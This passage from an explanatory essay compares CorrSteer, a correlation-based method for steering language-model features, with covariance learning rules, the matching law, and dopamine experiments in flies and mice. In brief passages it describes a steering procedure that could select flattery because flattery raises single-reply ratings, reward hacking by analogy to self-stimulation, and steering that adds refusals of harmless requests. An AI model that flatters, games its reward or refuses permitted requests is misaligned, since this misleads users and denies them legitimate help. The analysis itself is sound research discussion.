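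Shared noise can reduce the problem. If the thousand units varied together in ten groups, a rule would have to estimate only ten effects, though it could not separate the effects of units within a group. Scott and Frank consider this kind of departure from the gradient useful, presumably when the groups suit the task. CorrSteer doesn't get this benefit because it never moves a whole group of features together.

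Adding features does not slow CorrSteer's data collection, because the same 4,000 answers provide a correlation for every feature. However, CorrSteer has trouble detecting causes that are spread across many features. If 1,000 independent features contributed equally to success and nothing else mattered, each would have a correlation of at most 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03, well below the 0.07 that the highest of 16,384 irrelevant features could reach by chance. With ten contributing features, each correlation could be as high as 0.32. CorrSteer is therefore more likely to detect causes that a few features capture, which may often include answer format and tone. It will tend to miss information about correctness if that information is spread across many features, as CORAL assumes.

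### Why covariance rules produce matching

Animals that repeatedly choose between options often divide their choices in proportion to the rewards they get from each. Richard Herrnstein described this pattern, called the matching law, in 1961. If a pigeon gets 30 of its 40 pieces of food from the left key, the law predicts that it will make 75% of its pecks there. If it pecks 100 times in total, it gets 30 pieces for 75 pecks on the left and 10 pieces for 25 pecks on the right, or 0.4 pieces per peck on both keys. Matching therefore means that every option the animal uses gives the same average reward per choice.

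Loewenstein and Seung (2006), in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, proved that covariance rules lead to this behaviour. The main step is short when there are two options. Let *p*₁ be the probability of choosing option 1 and *N* the activity that the rule uses. If activity affects the reward only through the choice, the derivation in *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* gives

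Cov(*R*, *N*) = *p*₁ × (E[*N* | 1] − E[*N*]) × (E[*R* | 1] − E[*R* | 2])

Here E[*N* | 1] and E[*R* | 1] are the average activity and reward when the animal chooses option 1. A covariance rule stops changing a connection, on average, when the covariance is zero. If the animal still uses both options and its activity differs between them, the first two factors are not zero. The last factor must then be zero, so both options give the same average reward per choice. This result doesn't depend on the wiring of the network or the details of its cells.

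Before it reaches that point, the rule shifts choices towards whichever option has been paying more than average:

d*p*₁/d*t* = *η* *p*₁ (E[*R* | 1] − E[*R*])

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, and it has the same form as the selection term of the Price equation, with "chooses option 1" as the trait. The rule works well when each option's odds of reward are fixed. *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* includes a simulation in which one option was rewarded 75% of the time and the other 25%. The network started with no preference and moved towards the better option. The reward per choice can never become equal for the two options in this task, so the rule keeps shifting choices until the network hardly ever picks the worse one.

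### When matching earns less

Matching can yield less than the maximum reward when a choice affects later rewards. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* (Sakai and Fukai, 2008) gives an example in which the average reward depends on the current choice and the one before it.

| | After choosing 1 | After choosing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose 1 now | 0 | 1 |
| Choose 2 now | 0.2 | 0.4 |

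Suppose the animal picks option 1 with a fixed probability *p*, regardless of its previous choice. Option 1 gives an average reward of 1 − *p*, and option 2 gives an average reward of 0.2*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 − 0.2*p*.

| Share of choices for option 1 | Reward per choice of 1 | Reward per choice of 2 | Overall reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
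| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best fixed probability of choosing option 1 is 25%. At that probability, option 1 yields more than twice as much reward per choice as option 2, so a covariance rule increases the probability of choosing it. But each choice of option 1 also lowers the reward on the next trial, whichever option the animal picks then. The rule leaves out this loss because it arrives one trial late, so the probability keeps rising until both options yield 0.25 per choice, which is less than the animal would get by choosing each option half the time at random.

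Loewenstein and Seung show that a rule driven by the sum of the covariances with all past activity would maximise the reward instead. Sakai and Fukai also suggest letting the animal's choice depend on its previous one, so that it could alternate between the options and earn 0.6. They show that matching and maximising coincide if the animal takes into account everything in its history that affects the reward, unless learning gets stuck at a local optimum.

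Matching is common in people and animals even where another policy would earn more, according to *Spatial Generalization in Operant Learning*, a study of professional basketball players. But the loss is often modest. *Matching provides efficient decisions* found that matching earned an average of 90.2% of the possible maximum across a range of choice situations, and 92.0% when the decision-maker evaluated the options a second time.

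Whether matching loses any reward depends on how rewards return after an animal takes them. Guo and Hermundstad (2025), in *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*, compare a shop shelf, which a worker restocks once it is empty, with a beehive, where every visit scares the bees away and delays the honey. Matching is often the best policy when all the options work in the same way, but the best policy can be quite different when some are like the shelf and others like the hive. Sakai and Fukai's example is therefore a deliberately unfavourable case for matching.

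CorrSteer makes only one update, so it cannot settle into matching, which takes repeated updates. But the mistake that leads to matching can occur in a single update. If an animal chose option 1 exactly 25% of the time, the covariance would be positive, and acting on it would lower the reward. The same could happen with steering if each answer affected the scores of later ones. In the benchmarks that Cho and colleagues used, the prompts are independent, so answers don't affect later scores.

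This problem could arise in a long conversation where users rate each reply separately. Flattery might raise the rating of one reply while making later ones less useful, much as option 1 spoils the next trial. A program that correlated features with individual ratings could then select a feature for flattery, even though flattery lowered the average rating. Giving the whole conversation one score would count the later losses but would make credit assignment harder. If the operator also repeated the procedure, it would tend to stop when the correlations disappeared, which might not be where the ratings were highest.

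### A test in fruit flies

*Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* (Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether fruit flies follow the matching law. A single fly in a Y-shaped chamber chose between two odours. The reward was a half-second pulse of red light that activated the fly's sugar-sensing cells, so the fly could receive many rewards without becoming full. The chance of a reward becoming available for an odour was fixed for 80 choices at a time and then changed. Once available, the reward remained so until the fly chose that odour.

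Over 54 such blocks from 18 flies, the ratio of choices closely followed the ratio of rewards. The flies undermatched slightly, meaning their choices were somewhat more even than their rewards. A strategy of repeating any rewarded choice and switching after any unrewarded one predicted their behaviour poorly. After the odds changed, the flies needed 15 to 20 choices to settle into a new pattern, which suggests they average rewards over several choices.

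Rajagopalan and colleagues conclude that a learning rule using the expected reward could explain this behaviour. They place the rule in the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that links odours with rewards. In a simpler task, flies without a particular dopamine receptor in the odour cells of this region showed no detectable learning.

Loewenstein's model predicts undermatching if the subtraction is incomplete, but undermatching has other possible explanations. The experiment also doesn't show that matching reduced the flies' rewards. Guo and Hermundstad found that matching is the best of the policies with fixed visiting rates when every option restocks only after a visitor has emptied it. Rewards that stay available until the fly collects them are close to this case. The experiment is therefore evidence that animals may learn by covariance, but not that doing so makes them choose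 badly.

### Which actions dopamine strengthens

In the maze example, an animal might learn to sniff at the wall because it happened to do so just before the turn. Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) observed this kind of error in mice and tracked how the mice corrected it (*Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*).

The mice moved freely in an open box, wearing a wireless motion sensor, and software sorted each mouse's movements into about 35 actions. The researchers picked one action as the target, and whenever the mouse performed it, pulses of light activated its dopamine cells for 0.6 seconds, producing a rise in dopamine similar to that from a sugar reward. Fifteen mice had dopamine cells that responded to the light, and ten control mice did not. The box had no lever or food, so any link between behaviour and dopamine had to come from the mice's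 movements.

Changes in the target action became clear after only 10 to 15 stimulations. At first, the mice also did more of the actions that resembled the target and those that they tended to perform shortly before it, while very different actions became rarer. Many moderately similar actions became more common and then declined, and with further stimulation the target eventually became the predominant action. Software errors can't explain the early increase in other actions, because the software stimulated the mice after the wrong action only about once in 98,000 times.

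When the researchers switched the target to a different action, the mice performed the new action more often and the old one returned to its original level. In another experiment, dopamine came only after a sequence of two actions. When the two were usually far apart in time, the mice first refined the action closer to the dopamine and then the earlier one.

In the monkeys that learned to control a single cell, neighbouring cells also tended to change their firing rates in the same direction as the rewarded one. But when the reward required it, monkeys could raise the rate of one cell while lowering that of another no more than a few hundred micrometres away. The changes in neighbouring cells are only indirect evidence of misplaced credit, since shared inputs could also cause them.

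CorrSteer has more information at the start than a mouse has after 15 stimulations. Its 4,000 answers include many that failed even though a feature was active, and these lower the feature's correlation. The mice had to collect such evidence by performing similar actions and getting no dopamine. CorrSteer also lacks the mice's preference for recent events, because pooling gives early and late tokens the same weight.

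The early spread to similar actions does have a counterpart in CorrSteer. If two features are nearly always active together and only one helps, their correlations with the score will be almost equal however many answers CorrSteer collects. Finding out which one helps requires changing one without the other. The mice did this in effect whenever they performed a similar action instead of the target, and they kept adjusting afterwards. CorrSteer makes such a change at most once per feature, in CorrSteer-P's validation test.

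### Self-stimulation

Experimenters can trigger dopamine release without the food or other benefit that normally causes it. In experiments that Bech and colleagues review, mice learned to press a lever that activated their own dopamine cells, and some kept pressing even when they also received a foot shock. Mice in Tang and colleagues' experiment also reorganised their behaviour around a signal that brought them no food.

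This resembles reward hacking, since the internal signal rises while the animal gains nothing or suffers harm. But the researchers built the shortcut for the mice, so the mice did not discover a flaw in an existing system. Their lever-pressing also doesn't prove that they pursued dopamine as a goal. Turner makes a similar argument about AI, that training a system with rewards doesn't necessarily make it want them.

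Steering can fail in a similar way whenever the score omits a harmful effect. In the HarmBench experiment, that effect was the extra refusals of harmless requests, which correspond to the shock.

The two cases differ in what happens after someone corrects the reward. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, mice kept performing the second target action only as long as stimulation followed it. A steering vector continues to affect the model's behaviour after an operator repairs the grader, until the operator removes or recalculates the vector. Removing it ends its effect immediately, whereas the mice took time to unlearn the action.

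### Teaching signals for individual neurons

The theory behind most of these biases assumes that every connection receives the same reward signal, but the cortex may have more specific information. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained mice to control two intermingled groups of four or five cells through a device that read the cells' activity. Because the researchers chose how this activity affected the reward, they could look for teaching signals that matched each cell's role. They report such signals in the cells' dendrites, the branches that receive input from other cells.

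Signals of this kind would bring learning in the cortex closer to gradient training, in which each unit gets its own error signal. They are compatible with a broadcast dopamine signal in the striatum, because different parts of the brain may learn in different ways. Frémaux and Gerstner describe evidence that dopamine responds to novelty as well as reward, and they suggest that connections could combine several chemical signals.

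Animals' ability to learn precise skills is weak evidence that a single broadcast score is enough for good credit assignment, because cells, at least in the cortex, may also receive individual learning signals. CorrSteer's features receive only a shared score for each answer.
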